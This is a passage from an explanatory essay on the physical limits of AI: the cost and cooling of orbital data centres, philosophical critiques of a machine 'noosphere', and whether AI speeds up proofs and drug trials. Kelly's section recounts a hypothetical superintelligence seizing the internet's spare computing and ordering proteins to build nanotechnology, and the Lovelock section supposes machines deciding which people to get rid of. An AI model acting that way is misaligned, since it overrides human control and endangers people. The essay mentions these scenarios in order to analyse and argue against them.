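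Hotter radiators can be much smaller. At 370 kelvin, a gigawatt needs less than half a square kilometre. But heat flows only from hot to cold, so without a heat pump the radiator has to stay cooler than the chips. Each Starmind satellite has 110 square metres of two-sided radiator, which would have to reach about 376 kelvin to get rid of 250 kilowatts, even if it were perfectly black, but Musk has said that AI chips are designed to run at 370 kelvin. Unless SpaceX uses heat pumps or hotter chips, the satellites probably can't run at peak power for long.

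Weight is a bigger problem than area. The International Space Station's radiators remove about 13 watts of heat per kilogram, so removing a gigawatt would take 77,000 tonnes of them. Forethought thinks carbon-fibre panels could remove 170 to 360 watts per kilogram. That would cut the weight to between 2,800 and 5,900 tonnes, and cooling would make up only 2–5% of the total cost. Nobody has flown such panels on this scale, but if they work, cooling won't prevent data centres from being built in orbit.

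### Radiation, repairs and communication

Radiation in orbit damages chips over time and can flip individual bits. Google tested one of its chips in a proton beam and estimated that a shielded chip would receive about 750 rad over five years, a dose its researchers considered acceptable. Flipped bits would still need error correction.

Chips fail routinely, and repairs are harder in orbit than on the ground, where a technician can replace the failed chips. Forethought assumes that an orbital data centre would lose 9% of its computing capacity each year. After five years 62% would be left, and much of the equipment that powered and cooled the dead chips would be useless. The true rate is uncertain because nobody has run large numbers of these chips in orbit for several years.

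A signal from a satellite 650 kilometres up takes about two milliseconds to reach the ground, or longer if other satellites relay it. Moving enough data between satellites is a harder problem than this delay. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to keep exchanging results, and van Berkel cites an analysis in which these exchanges took 20–50% of the training time even on the ground.

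He compared 8,000 racks of chips on the ground with 8,000 satellites, each linked by laser to its neighbours, and calculated how much data half of each network could send to the other half at once. With links of equal speed, the ground network could carry at least ten times as much as satellites arranged in a cube, and 45 times as much as satellites in a flat sheet. He concluded that orbit might suit inference (running a finished model), but that training the largest models there is unlikely to be competitive. So even if many AI systems ran in orbit, companies would probably still train their successors on Earth, and that training takes much of the generation time.

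### Would it be cheaper?

Van Berkel reports that Musk estimated in October 2025 that space would offer the cheapest AI computing within two to three years. If the first Starmind satellite flies in late 2027, SpaceX will have about a year left to meet that estimate. Musk also said that launching a million tonnes of satellites a year would add 100 GW of computing capacity annually, which allows 10 kilograms per kilowatt. Turyshev calculates that each kilowatt would need 34 to 59 kilograms, with the solar panels, batteries and radiators alone accounting for 29.

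Starcloud, which is even more optimistic, forecasts energy at about $0.002 per kilowatt-hour, compared with $0.045 for wholesale electricity in the United States. This assumes that a single $5 million launch can carry a 40-megawatt data centre, which would weigh at least 1,360 tonnes by Turyshev's figures. Forethought expects a fully reusable Starship, the rocket SpaceX is developing, to lift only about 150 tonnes.

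Launches cost roughly $1,500 per kilogram today. At 40 kilograms per kilowatt, launching a gigawatt of computing would cost $60 billion. The IEA estimates that an entire data centre of that size on the ground, including its chips, costs $40–50 billion.

Forethought modelled the cost of 1 GW over five years, with computing hardware at $25.6 billion in every case.

| Location and assumptions | Total cost ($ billion) | Everything except computing hardware ($ billion) |
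|---|---|---|
| Earth, connected to the grid | 37.6 | 12.0 |
| Earth, own solar and gas power | 36.8 | 11.2 |
| Earth, off-grid with full battery backup | 42.5 | 16.9 |
| Orbit, launch at $250 per kilogram | 48.2 | 22.6 |
| Orbit, launch at $100 per kilogram | 35.0 | 9.4 |
| Orbit, launch at $50 per kilogram | 30.3 | 4.7 |

The two cheaper orbital cases also assume lighter equipment. Orbit breaks even with Earth at a launch price of around $100 per kilogram, a fifteenth of today's price, which would require each Starship to fly about ten times. By early 2026 SpaceX had reused a Starship booster but had not yet recovered an upper stage for reuse. Computing hardware costs the same everywhere, so even if everything else in orbit were free, the total cost would fall by only about a third. A company that wants to avoid the grid queue can also build its own solar and gas plant on Earth for about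 the price of a grid-connected site, provided it can get the turbines.

Forecasters who don't sell rockets or satellites are more cautious than Musk. The consultancy BCG estimates that orbital computing would cost 2.5 to 3 times as much as computing on the ground today, and doubts that it will become competitive. Bain, another consultancy, thinks it could start to expand in the early 2030s. Forethought expects orbit's share of computing to be negligible before 2030, but finds it credible that much or even most new capacity could go there during the 2030s. Even Google, which has an interest in the idea succeeding, estimates around 2035, and only if launch prices fall to about $200 per kilogram. Musk's date looks much too early by any of these estimates.

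### What moving to orbit would change

Besides avoiding the queues for land, water and grid connections, satellites would send most of their waste heat into space. That would be an advantage if computing grew large enough for its heat to warm the Earth. But computing in orbit would still depend on material supply, because the chips would come from the same factories. Musk's 100 GW a year would need four times as many AI servers as memory makers can currently equip. Forethought thinks chip production may have become the main limit by the time Starship is ready.

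Putting data centres in orbit would shift some of the energy demand from power stations to rockets and satellite factories. A Starship launch uses about 4,500 tonnes of liquid oxygen and methane. If about 1,000 tonnes of that is methane, it contains roughly 5 × 10¹³ joules. At 40 kilograms per kilowatt, a 150-tonne load would supply 3.75 megawatts of computing and take about five months to deliver as much energy as the methane contained. Binder's plastic-film panels on the ground would take about ten days to generate as much energy as was used to build them.

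Satellites can also collide, and the debris can destroy others nearby. The FCC requires SpaceX to submit a final plan for dealing with debris before it puts any Starmind satellites above 600 kilometres. Pollution may be harder to control. Satellites in low orbit last about five years and then burn up in the atmosphere, so a network of a million would need about 200,000 replacements a year. Van Berkel describes a US government simulation in which 10,000 tonnes of satellites burned up each year, and the aluminium oxide they left changed temperatures in part of the upper atmosphere by 1.5 °C. If Starmind's satellites weighed two tonnes each, like SpaceX's latest design for its Starlink internet network, 40 times as much material would burn up each year as in the simulation.

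## The noosphere: the charge that machine intelligence would form a layer apart from nature

A million computing satellites would surround the Earth with a literal layer of machines. In the 1920s, the Jesuit Teilhard de Chardin, the Russian geochemist Vladimir Vernadsky and the French philosopher Édouard Le Roy developed the idea of a layer of thought around the planet. They called it the noosphere, from the Greek word for mind, and all three welcomed it. Later critics of technology have used a similar image to object that machines form a world of their own, apart from the living one.

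The charge can mean that machine intelligence would form a layer of thought with no physical base, which would be exempt from the laws of physics. It can also mean that the layer would ignore or displace living nature, which it could do while obeying all of those laws.

### Teilhard's layer above the biosphere

In *The Formation of the Noosphere* (1947), Teilhard de Chardin described "an added planetary layer" of thinking substance, growing "outside and above the biosphere". His argument was biological. Other animals turn their limbs into tools, such as wings or digging paws, and their species keep branching apart. People keep their tools separate from their bodies, so they stay adaptable. They also know that they know, which lets them share ideas and work together. As their numbers grow on a planet of limited size, the human branches press back together and join.

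Teilhard described the resulting layer as if it were a body. In his account, schools and libraries pass on knowledge that genes can't carry, and machines depend on each other so closely that they form "a single gigantic network girdling the earth". He counted the electronic computers of the 1940s as part of the layer's brain because they made thought faster. He welcomed unemployment, since people freed from manual work could do research.

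In his posthumous book *The Phenomenon of Man*, Teilhard treated consciousness as an effect of the complex organisation of matter. He predicted a more literal detachment from matter than any other author in this debate, but he expected it only at the end of human history, which he thought might be several million years away. Human thought would then converge on a single point, Omega, which he identified with God, and the mind would detach itself from its "material matrix".

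Teilhard's main reason was that people can foresee death. He argued that they would stop working if they knew that everything they made would be destroyed, so something must survive. But people's need for something to survive doesn't show that anything will. The prediction also fits badly with his own law. If consciousness comes from complex arrangements of matter, taking away the matter should end it. Teilhard replied that in very complex beings consciousness takes charge of the arrangement, as when people invent things. That is true, but the consciousness that does the inventing still depends on a brain, which is made of matter.

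### Vernadsky's new stage of the biosphere

In *The Biosphere and the Noosphere*, Vernadsky (1945) used the same word for a new state of the biosphere, in which people have become a large-scale geological force. He wrote that man "cannot be separated" from the biosphere, because every organism depends on its surroundings for food and air.

His evidence was chemical. Metallic iron is rare in nature, but industry was producing billions of tons of it. Industry was also making metallic aluminium, which he believed had never existed on Earth before, and a growing number of new compounds. People had also changed the air and the coastal seas. He compared these changes with earlier ones in the history of life, such as the first animal skeletons and the first forests.

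To show that this power did not come from mankind's bulk, Vernadsky borrowed the economist Lujo Brentano's calculation that everyone alive, standing on one square metre each, would not fill Lake Constance. The lake would have held only about a quarter of the 1940s population, but the point holds. Vernadsky admitted that he could not explain how thought, which is not a form of energy, changes material processes. Part of the answer is that thinking takes place in brains and machines that use energy, and a small amount of energy can direct a much larger flow, as when a driver presses a pedal to control the fuel that moves a lorry.

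Vernadsky insisted that his noosphere was "neither a mystery nor faith creation", as quoted in *The Noospheric Concept of Evolution, Globalization and Big History*. That description fits his account of the chemistry. In the middle of the Second World War, he also claimed that democratic ideals were "in tune" with geological processes and that people could therefore face the future with confidence. The description fits this claim less well, because no measurement of iron or aluminium could support it.

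### Mind through matter, or out of it

Kurzweil resembles Teilhard much more than Vernadsky. In *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, Bess groups Kurzweil with Teilhard because both treat history as growth towards a built-in goal, like an acorn growing into an oak. Both also see machines as the next stage of evolution and expect them to bring minds together.

Bess adds that both men expected humankind to fill all physical matter with mind. This is true of Kurzweil, who expects intelligence to "saturate matter and energy" (quoted in Vaccari, 2020, *Neosubstantivism as Cosmotechnics*). Teilhard expected nearly the opposite. He doubted that human bodies could adapt to other planets, and thought it unlikely that two civilisations would reach similar stages at the same time. He therefore expected the noosphere to "close in upon itself in isolation" and leave the material world without spreading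 through space. Vernadsky, by contrast, thought people would probably travel beyond the Earth.

The charge that intelligence would separate from matter fits Teilhard's last stage but not Kurzweil's. A critic could more fairly object that the intelligence Kurzweil describes would alter all matter.

### A noosphere limited by its electricity supply

Lahoz-Beltra (2014), in *The 'crisis of noosphere' as a limiting factor*, put a physical base under the noosphere by equating it with the Internet. Lahoz-Beltra, a mathematical biologist in Madrid, then asked whether the world could produce enough electricity for it to keep growing until the singularity. He simulated three scenarios:

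1. The Internet holds 1,000 exabytes of data in 2013 (an exabyte is 10¹⁸ bytes), and the total grows exponentially.
2. The Internet lives on electricity as foxes live on rabbits, so each limits the other.
3. The same model also includes pressure from the depletion of energy resources.

He concluded from the first scenario that the Internet would need 66% of the world's electricity by 2045, Kurzweil's date for the singularity. By about 2062 the Internet would need all of the world's electricity, the output of 1,500 nuclear power stations. The noosphere would then collapse, perhaps taking part of the biosphere with it.

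The calculations don't support these dates. Lahoz-Beltra used three different growth rates for data without noticing the conflict. The last column of the table shows when the Internet would have used all the world's electricity if its power use had grown as fast as its data, starting from his figure of 2% in 2013.

| Growth rate | Where he used it | Data in 2030 (exabytes) | All electricity used by |
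|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every two years | his stated assumption | 360,000 | 2024 |
| Doubling every year | his figure for 2045 | 130 million | 2018 |
| Doubling every four months | his equation, y = 1,000e²ᵗ | 6 × 10¹⁷ | about the start of 2015 |

None of this happened, and data centres' share was still below 2% in 2025. His electricity figures match a rule that adds 30 power stations every year, not any of the three curves. By 2045 that would mean 33 times as much power for four billion times as much data, so each byte would need about 130 million times less energy. Yet he presents the result as what would happen with current technology. He also wrote that the data of 2030 would equal 21% of the number of atoms in the universe. The correct fraction is 10⁻⁶¹; he apparently divided the exponents of 10¹⁷ and 10⁷⁸ instead of the numbers themselves.

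The second scenario uses the Lotka–Volterra equations, which biologists use for predators and prey. If E is the supply of electricity and N the size of the noosphere, then

dE/dt = E(1 − N)

dN/dt = N(E − 10)

E and N are in balance when E = 10 and N = 1. But Lahoz-Beltra started his run at E = 0.02, with far too little electricity, which sets off enormous swings. In an exact solution, N rises to about 57 and falls to about 8 × 10⁻²⁴. If N = 1 stands for 1,000 exabytes, the Internet would shrink to less than one bit before it recovered. The third scenario subtracts 0.01E² from the growth of the electricity supply, and the swings gradually die down.

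Lahoz-Beltra called the predator model a metaphor. It shows that two quantities can coexist if each limits the other, but he took none of its numbers from measurements of the Internet, and power stations don't reproduce as animals do. The model can't predict when a crisis will happen or show that one will. It can only illustrate his premise that data could not keep growing exponentially on a limited power supply if each byte always needed the same amount of power. That premise is sound. He didn't think it ruled out a singularity, and he proposed new computers with DNA for memory, which would use far less power and copy themselves or shut down as the supply changed.

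### Ellul: an environment made of techniques

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul made a different charge, which would still apply if computers became more efficient. He used "technique" to mean the search for the most efficient method in every field, so the term covers office procedures as well as engines. Techniques depend on each other. A car needs roads, fuel and traffic laws, and each of these requires further techniques. Ellul concluded that techniques form a system that grows by its own rules, and that people have to adapt to it as they once adapted to nature.

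In *The Technological Society*, Ellul predicted that there would soon be no natural environment left, and wrote that the natural and artificial worlds obey laws that "have nothing in common". Taken literally, the second claim is wrong about physics. His own example was a hydroelectric plant that leads a waterfall into pipes, but the water in the pipes falls under the same gravity, and a drought will stop it. In *The Technological System* (1977), he wrote more carefully that the technological environment could not exist without nature's support and resources, but that it replaces nature as the surroundings in which people live. A family in a tower block may deal for weeks only with lifts, screens and timetables, although all its food began in soil or water.

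Ellul's charge of displacement therefore requires a physical connection to nature. A layer without one would not need to dam rivers. If Binder's solar panels covered all land, they would give machine intelligence an enormous physical base and leave almost no room for forests.

Ellul's moral conclusion depends on the claim that the system grows by its own rules whatever people decide, which is much harder to test than how much land cities and farms have taken over. According to *Ellul and Technique*, a summary of his thought, it matters little whether people learn to use any one technique well, because the ethical problem concerns the whole system. This seems too strong. Governments phased out the refrigerants that were destroying the ozone layer and kept refrigerators, so a choice about one technique can matter a great deal to living things.

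Vaccari sees in the singularity Ellul's picture of technology accelerating by itself, except that Kurzweil's readers are supposed to look forward to this rather than fear it. Vaccari objects that this encourages people to wait passively while a few companies decide what to build. He also quotes Zoltan Istvan, who ran for US president for the Transhumanist Party and wrote that what people are doing to the planet is "not as important" as what they are achieving as a species. Istvan speaks only for himself, but he does express the indifference to living nature that critics object to.

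### Arendt: looking at the Earth from outside

The political philosopher Hannah Arendt opened *The Human Condition* (1958) with the launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. She was struck that some people greeted it as a first step towards escape from the Earth, the only known place where people can live without artificial help. She traced this wish to a change in science that she called earth alienation. It began with Galileo's telescope, as scientists learned to look at the Earth as if from a distant point in the universe. They later learned to set off processes on Earth, such as nuclear fusion, that otherwise occur in stars.

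Arendt meant a detachment of standpoint and understanding, since a physicist who describes the Earth from outside still depends on it to live. She noticed that scientists could prove and apply mathematical results that nobody could put into ordinary language. She warned that if people can do things they can't think or talk about, they may need machines to think for them. Her account of how science changed is a historical claim, but her warning is political because she thought that citizens, and not scientists alone, should decide how to use such knowledge.

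Seeing the Earth from outside has also tied people more closely to it, since they learned much of what they know about the changing climate from satellites and computer models. In *Artificial Earth*, Andersson (2023) argues that attempts to control nature have made it less controllable, and that nobody now has a safe position from which to watch the results. This weakens both the idea that science has carried people away from the Earth and Ellul's forecast that technique would absorb it. But it doesn't answer Arendt's worry about language, because a citizen who can't follow how a climate model works has to trust the people or machines that do.

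### Cera: technology as a neo-environment

The Italian philosopher Agostino Cera argues in *The Technocene or Technology as (Neo)Environment* (2017) that people are losing a kind of detachment they need. He starts from a distinction taken from the biologist Jakob von Uexküll and the philosopher Martin Heidegger. An animal has an environment, which it fits so closely that it can't step back and look at it. A human being fits nowhere in particular and has to build a place to live. This distance gives people what Cera calls a world, and lets them wonder at it.

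Cera argues that people must now adapt to technology as completely as an animal must adapt to its environment. They feel obliged to make whatever they can make, and they come to see themselves as outdated parts that need upgrading. If the process were completed, they would be as absorbed in technology as an animal is in its surroundings. He calls this "feralization". In this account, people have lost touch with nature by becoming too attached to technology.

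Cera acknowledges that he is making a value judgement, and he recommends "anthropological conservatism", a refusal to be ashamed of being merely human. People can share that value without accepting his biology. His sharp line between humans and animals is doubtful, since crows make tools and many animals learn to live in cities. His forecast is also hard to test. Someone who complains about being unable to put down a phone has, to that extent, stepped back from it. Cera treats full absorption as a danger that has not yet come about, but he gives no way to measure whether it is getting closer.

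### Hui: one closed system

The philosopher Yuk Hui is the only one of the four who aims the charge at the singularity by name. According to Frisch (2022), in *Hegel and AGI*, Hui calls it the "final point of Noöspheric reflection", which turns Teilhard's hope into a threat. His argument has three premises:

1. Cultures differ in how they connect technology with morality and the order of the universe. Hui calls these connections cosmotechnics.
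2. Modern machines are recursive, meaning that they feed their results back into their own operation. They can absorb unexpected events and adjust, so technology increasingly behaves like a living organism.
3. These machines are joining into one global system that follows a single, Western form of reason.

If the system were completed, other ways of knowing would disappear, and people would hand over even their own role in knowing. Frisch cites Netflix as a small example, since its algorithms choose films that viewers once chose for themselves. Hui proposes breaking up the system by developing many kinds of technology from different traditions.

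"Closed" here means that nothing remains outside the system to challenge it. A closed system can still depend on things outside it, as today's AI chips depend on helium, memory factories and power stations. Whether ways of knowing are disappearing is a factual question, and rival AI companies in different countries would not be enough to refute Hui if they all used the same methods. The claim that the loss would be bad is a value judgement, but it also has a practical basis, because a world with a single method has no other to turn to when that method fails.

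Frisch contrasts this with the view of another philosopher, Reza Negarestani, who thinks the fear of replacement comes from mistaking accidental features of the human mind for things that any mind must have. If reason has always developed through artificial means, such as language and institutions, a thinking machine would continue that process. This is a fair reply to the idea that only human thinking is real thinking. It is a weaker reply to Hui's complaint about uniformity, since a single system could reason well and still leave no room for any other.

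### Is machine intelligence natural?

Some writers reject the division between nature and technology. Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, calls the global network of machines the "technium". In passages that Vaccari quotes, Kelly argues that the technium grew out of the human mind, which grew out of life, which grew out of the self-organisation of matter. He therefore counts it as a seventh kingdom of nature. *Embracing The New Natural* (2024) similarly proposes to treat technological intelligence as real instead of "forever 'artificial'", in the hope of calming fears of annihilation.

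They are plainly right in one sense. Machines consist of ordinary atoms, obey physical law and come from an evolved species, much as a dam comes from beavers, so machine intelligence would have a physical base. But that is no reason to be less afraid, because natural things often destroy other natural things, as the asteroid that helped to kill off the dinosaurs did. Vaccari adds the political objection that if people come to see technology as a force of nature, they will stop asking who owns it and who benefits.

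### Lovelock's cool planet

James Lovelock, the scientist known for the Gaia hypothesis, offered a better reason to hope that machines would protect living things. His hypothesis holds that life and its surroundings form a system that keeps the Earth habitable. In *Novacene* (2019), he predicted that AI systems would develop into electronic beings that design themselves and think about 10,000 times faster than people. He argued that these beings would still need the Earth to stay cool. Electronic parts can stand more heat than flesh, but he thought neither kind of life could last on an ocean planet much hotter than about 50 °C. Forests, plankton and other organisms help keep the temperature down, so the machines would have a reason to protect them.

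Lovelock thus accepted that machine intelligence would be a new form of life but denied that it would be indifferent to the old one. His argument rests on factual claims, any one of which could be wrong. Machines might cool the planet another way, for example with mirrors in space. They might leave, since computers in orbit don't need a cool Earth. Their waste heat could also become the main threat. Balbi and Lingam's warming of 42 °C would bring the average temperature to about 57 °C, so machines that stayed on Earth would have to limit their growth as well as protect the forests.

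The shared interest is also limited. Machines that wanted a cool planet would need enough plants and plankton to regulate the climate, but not elephants or people. Lovelock thought that they might see us much as we see plants, and hoped that they would keep us for company. Even if they looked after us as gardeners look after plants, they could still decide which of us to get rid of.

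## Proofs and medicines: what thinking can settle without experiments

Lovelock expected electronic beings to think about 10,000 times faster than people. They would not get everything done that much faster, because much work has to wait for something outside the mind. A mathematician can find and check a proof without measuring anything, but a doctor who wants to know whether a drug works has to give it to patients and wait for their bodies to respond. AI has recently done a large part of both kinds of work, and the delays were very different.

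### A proof in 88 hours

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to moving fluids. Engineers use them to design aircraft, and forecasters use them to predict the weather. The equations treat a fluid as a continuous substance rather than separate molecules. In 1934 Jean Leray proved that they have solutions in a generalised sense, but nobody knew whether a flow that starts smoothly always stays smooth or can develop a mathematical singularity, in which the fluid's speed grows without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its Millennium Prize Problems and offered $1 million for a solution.

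OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company's AI agents proved that such a singularity can happen. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI set groups of agents to work on every open Millennium problem. For Navier–Stokes, some groups tried to prove that flows stay smooth, and others tried to prove that they can break down. Nearly 100 agents also answered an easier question about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours. OpenAI's staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that answer to build on. The successful group ran about 10,000 agents at once and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. Its solution is a vortex that shrinks, stretches and spins ever faster under a smooth outside force, while its total energy stays finite.

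The agents never had to wait for anything outside their computers. The official problem statement defines exactly what counts as an answer, and measuring real water could not have helped. The agents could run code and draw on existing mathematics in a stored copy of the internet, but they needed no new data. A failed approach used up only computing time, and thousands of agents could try approaches at once. They produced about 130 billion tokens, or fragments of words, on this problem. One person typing 40 words a minute without a break would need more than 4,000 years to write that much.

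Checking the proof didn't require the outside world either. Another OpenAI model took 17 hours to translate it into Lean, a programming language in which a computer accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules. People still have to confirm that the theorem in Lean is the one they meant to prove, but that is much easier than checking the whole argument. Quanta Magazine reports that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result.

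The agents did depend on people and machines. Scientific American traces the idea of using the outside force to the mathematicians Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had used that approach to solve the frictionless version in August, with help from Anthropic's models. Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI tackled the problem after learning of the pair's method, and OpenAI denies seeing their work. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), the computing cost millions of dollars. A mind without a large supply of chips and electricity could not have worked this fast.

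The proof also settles only what the equations imply. Scientific American notes that infinite speed is impossible in nature. A real fluid consists of molecules, so the equations stop describing it near the singularity. Solomonoff's timetable likewise stops describing the real world near its own singularity.

### Rentosertib, from target to phase 3

Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF) scars the lungs, and half of patients die within about three to four years. The biotechnology company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose which protein a new drug should block and to design the drug, now called rentosertib.

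Ren, Aliper and colleagues (2024) describe the early steps in *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*. One program ranked possible targets using patient tissue data, scientific papers, grant applications and trial records. It ranked a protein called TNIK first. Other researchers had linked TNIK to processes that drive scarring, but nobody had studied it as a target for treating IPF. A second program then designed molecules to fit a pocket in the protein.

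Even this stage needed a laboratory. Chemists made the most promising molecules and tested them. The early ones blocked TNIK well, but they hardly dissolved in water and liver enzymes broke them down too quickly, so the team had to revise the design. Going from the search for a target to a drug candidate took about 18 months, compared with the three to five years that *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI* gives as typical. Insilico now reports an average of 13 months from starting a project to naming a candidate.

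The researchers next tried the drug on mice with damaged lungs. Two weeks of treatment reduced the scarred area by more than 75% at the higher doses. They then tested its safety in 78 healthy volunteers, some of whom took it daily for a week.

Insilico Medicine's *AI Meets IPF* describes the first completed trial in patients, a phase 2a trial at 22 sites in China. Doctors enrolled 71 people over nine months from June 2023 and gave each rentosertib or a placebo for 12 weeks. The last patient finished in August 2024, and the results came out in June 2025. The main measure of benefit was forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9) among the 18 patients on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 (−116.1 to 75.6) among the 17 on placebo.

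That is encouraging, since doctors usually regard about 80 millilitres as the smallest change that matters to a patient. But the groups were tiny, and chance could still explain the result. A rough calculation from the two intervals puts the difference between the groups at 119 millilitres, with a range from just below zero to about 245. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* reports that seven patients on the highest dose and three on placebo had serious adverse events, which are serious medical problems during treatment, whether or not the drug caused them. Liver toxicity and diarrhoea were the most common reasons for stopping treatment.

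In September 2026 Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that the first patient had received the drug in a phase 3 trial. The company plans to enrol 320 patients at 47 centres in China and treat each for 52 weeks. The trial's leader, Zuojun Xu, expects approval to take three to four years from the start of phase 3 if all goes well.

| Step | Time | Did AI shorten it? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the target and designing the drug | about 18 months | yes, from a typical three to five years |
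| Reaching human trials | about 30 months from the start of the project | only through the faster design |
| Phase 2a, with 12 weeks of treatment | 14 months | no clear sign |
| Gap between phases 2a and 3 | 25 months | no clear sign |
| Phase 3, with 52 weeks of treatment, and approval | three to four years expected | no clear sign |

AJMC gives 30 months as the time to finish the first human trials, while Insilico gives it as the time to reach them. Either way, the later steps take most of the time. Adding hospitals can speed up recruitment, but even if all 320 patients joined on the same day, the phase 3 results would still take a year.

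The 25-month gap is harder to attribute to biology. It was longer than the whole search for the target and the drug, and starting the next trial did not require any patient to be in treatment. Companies use such gaps to analyse results, raise money, make more of the drug and get permission. AI could speed up some of this work, but regulators and investors would also have to move faster.

A failed trial wastes far more time than a slow search for a molecule, so AI would help most by choosing drugs that are more likely to work. It has made finding drugs to test much quicker, but there is only weak evidence so far that those drugs are more likely to succeed. According to AJMC, Insilico's own researchers noted in 2025 that AI-discovered drugs had failed in phase 2 about as often as other drugs. None had yet passed phase 3.

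### Kelly's "thinkism"

Kevin Kelly predicted this kind of delay in *Thinkism* (2008), a post on his blog The Technium. He imagined that people recognise a smarter-than-human AI on Kurzweil's 97th birthday, 12 February 2045, and said that "not much" would happen the next day. He was replying to a scenario in which the AI takes over the internet's spare computing power within hours, solves protein folding in a few more hours, and orders proteins from online laboratories. The proteins arrive two days later and assemble themselves into a machine that builds nanotechnology.

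Kelly called the mistake behind this scenario "thinkism", the belief that a mind can solve problems just by thinking about them well enough. He argued that no amount of thought about existing data would reveal how cells age, because the necessary data do not exist yet. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. A computer can simulate a cell faster than the cell lives, which is the advantage Vinge emphasised, but someone has to check the simulation against real cells, which still grow at their usual speed.

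The protein part of the scenario has proved more realistic than Kelly might have expected. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold can predict the shapes of many proteins, and its creators won a Nobel Prize. But AlphaFold learned from protein structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring, so it also supports his point about data.

His argument has a simple mathematical form, which computer engineers know as Amdahl's law. Suppose thinking takes a share p of a project and AI makes it s times faster. The whole project then becomes

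1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. Take a ten-year project with eight years of thinking and two of experiments, so that p = 0.8. If the thinking becomes ten times faster, the project takes 2.8 years. If it becomes instant, the project still takes two years, so the whole speeds up only fivefold. After that, a cleverer machine makes no difference at all.

| Share of the project that is thinking | Speed-up if thinking becomes instant |
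|---|---|
| 17% | 1.2 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 80% | 5 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

Rentosertib is close to the first row. If regulators approve it on Xu's schedule, the steps in its timetable will add up to at least 105 months, nearly nine years. Removing all 18 months of target search and drug design would still leave at least 87 months. The Navier–Stokes proof belongs at the other end of the table, beyond 99%, because the work was almost entirely computing.

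Kelly concluded that "you can relax" about a singularity in your lifetime, which goes further than his argument allows. He conceded that AI could greatly speed up science and ask questions that no person would think of. He didn't say how many experiments a project needs, and Amdahl's law doesn't determine that number. If the ten-year project spent its two years on eight experiments of three months each, and a better mind needed only two of them, the experiments would take six months. With instant thinking, the project would then go 20 times faster instead of five.

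### Amodei's limits, and the ways around them

Dario Amodei took up the same problem in 2024 in an essay called *Machines of Loving Grace*. He imagined millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times faster than a person, which he called a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He asked how much such an AI would gain from still more intelligence, just as an economist might ask what an air force gains from more pilots when it has run out of planes. His list of what would hold it back includes most of Kelly's points:

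1. The outside world moves at its own speed. Cells and animals take time to respond, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
2. Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
3. Some systems are so complex or chaotic that even a far better mind could predict them only slightly further ahead.
4. People impose limits through laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials.
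5. Some physical limits are absolute, such as the speed of light and the Landauer limit.

Amodei nevertheless expected AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. He argued that AI would find ways around most of these limits over time, but not around physical law. It might invent a test on cells that replaces a slow test on animals, design a better particle accelerator, or help to reform clinical trials. It could also analyse existing data and direct laboratory robots and human assistants to produce more.

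Robots would help most with experiments that don't depend on each other. If a cell culture takes a week to show a result, a robotic laboratory could get a thousand results in that week by running a thousand cultures at once. But a project that needs ten rounds, each based on the one before, would still take ten weeks. Like a minimum generation time in AI research, this delay allows very fast but not instant progress. For this reason Amodei was very sceptical that AI could deliver a century of biology in one year.

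His tenfold speed-up depends mainly on major discoveries, such as new ways to edit genes or measure cells. He estimated that about one such discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in biology, and thought that better minds could make them at least ten times as often. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes.

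CRISPR is a good counterexample to the strongest version of Kelly's argument, because some of the missing step was thinking. TNIK is a smaller counterexample. But hindsight makes such steps look easier than they were. A biologist in 1990 had thousands of odd features of bacteria to choose from, and would have needed laboratory work to find out which were useful. Amodei also noted that the same few researchers often make several major discoveries. He took this as a sign of skill, though they may also have had better laboratories and more money. His tenfold estimate is an informed guess by someone who has worked in biology and now runs an AI company.

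Amodei's reply on clinical trials is stronger. He argued that many trials are slow because the drugs barely work, so researchers need large studies to tell a small benefit from chance. By a standard rule of thumb, a trial needs about 16(σ/δ)² patients per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size δ, where σ measures how much results vary between patients. In rentosertib's phase 2a trial, σ was about 180 millilitres. Detecting the 119-millilitre difference would take about 37 patients per group, roughly twice as many as the trial had. Doubling the drug's effect would reduce that number to about nine, while halving it would raise the number to about 150.

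A very effective drug can therefore get through trials much faster, as the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 did. Regulators authorised them in about nine months, and Amodei thinks two months would have been enough. But a stronger effect reduces the number of patients a trial needs more reliably than it reduces the time, because a three-month trial can't directly show that a benefit lasts for a year.

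Researchers sometimes get around this with a marker, something they can measure early that predicts what will happen later. In the phase 2a trial, blood levels of a protein connected with scarring fell during treatment, and they tended to fall further in patients whose lungs improved. If that protein turned out to predict lung function a year later, future trials might need only weeks. But researchers would first have to follow patients for a year to find out. Finding a way around a delay can take as long as the delay itself, so only later work gets faster. Amodei allowed for this in his forecast, since he expected other factors to hold intelligence back at first. The years just after a superintelligence arrives could therefore look more like Kelly's forecast than the decade as a whole does.

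### Three frames of a falling apple

Kelly and Amodei assume that even a brilliant mind would need plenty of data, but Yudkowsky suggested that it might need very little. In his short story *That Alien Message* (2008), people in a world full of potential Einsteins see the stars change in brightness and study the changes as a message. Yudkowsky's point is that even Einstein used only a tiny part of what he could have learned from his evidence. He wrote that a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, "by the time it had seen the third frame of a falling apple".

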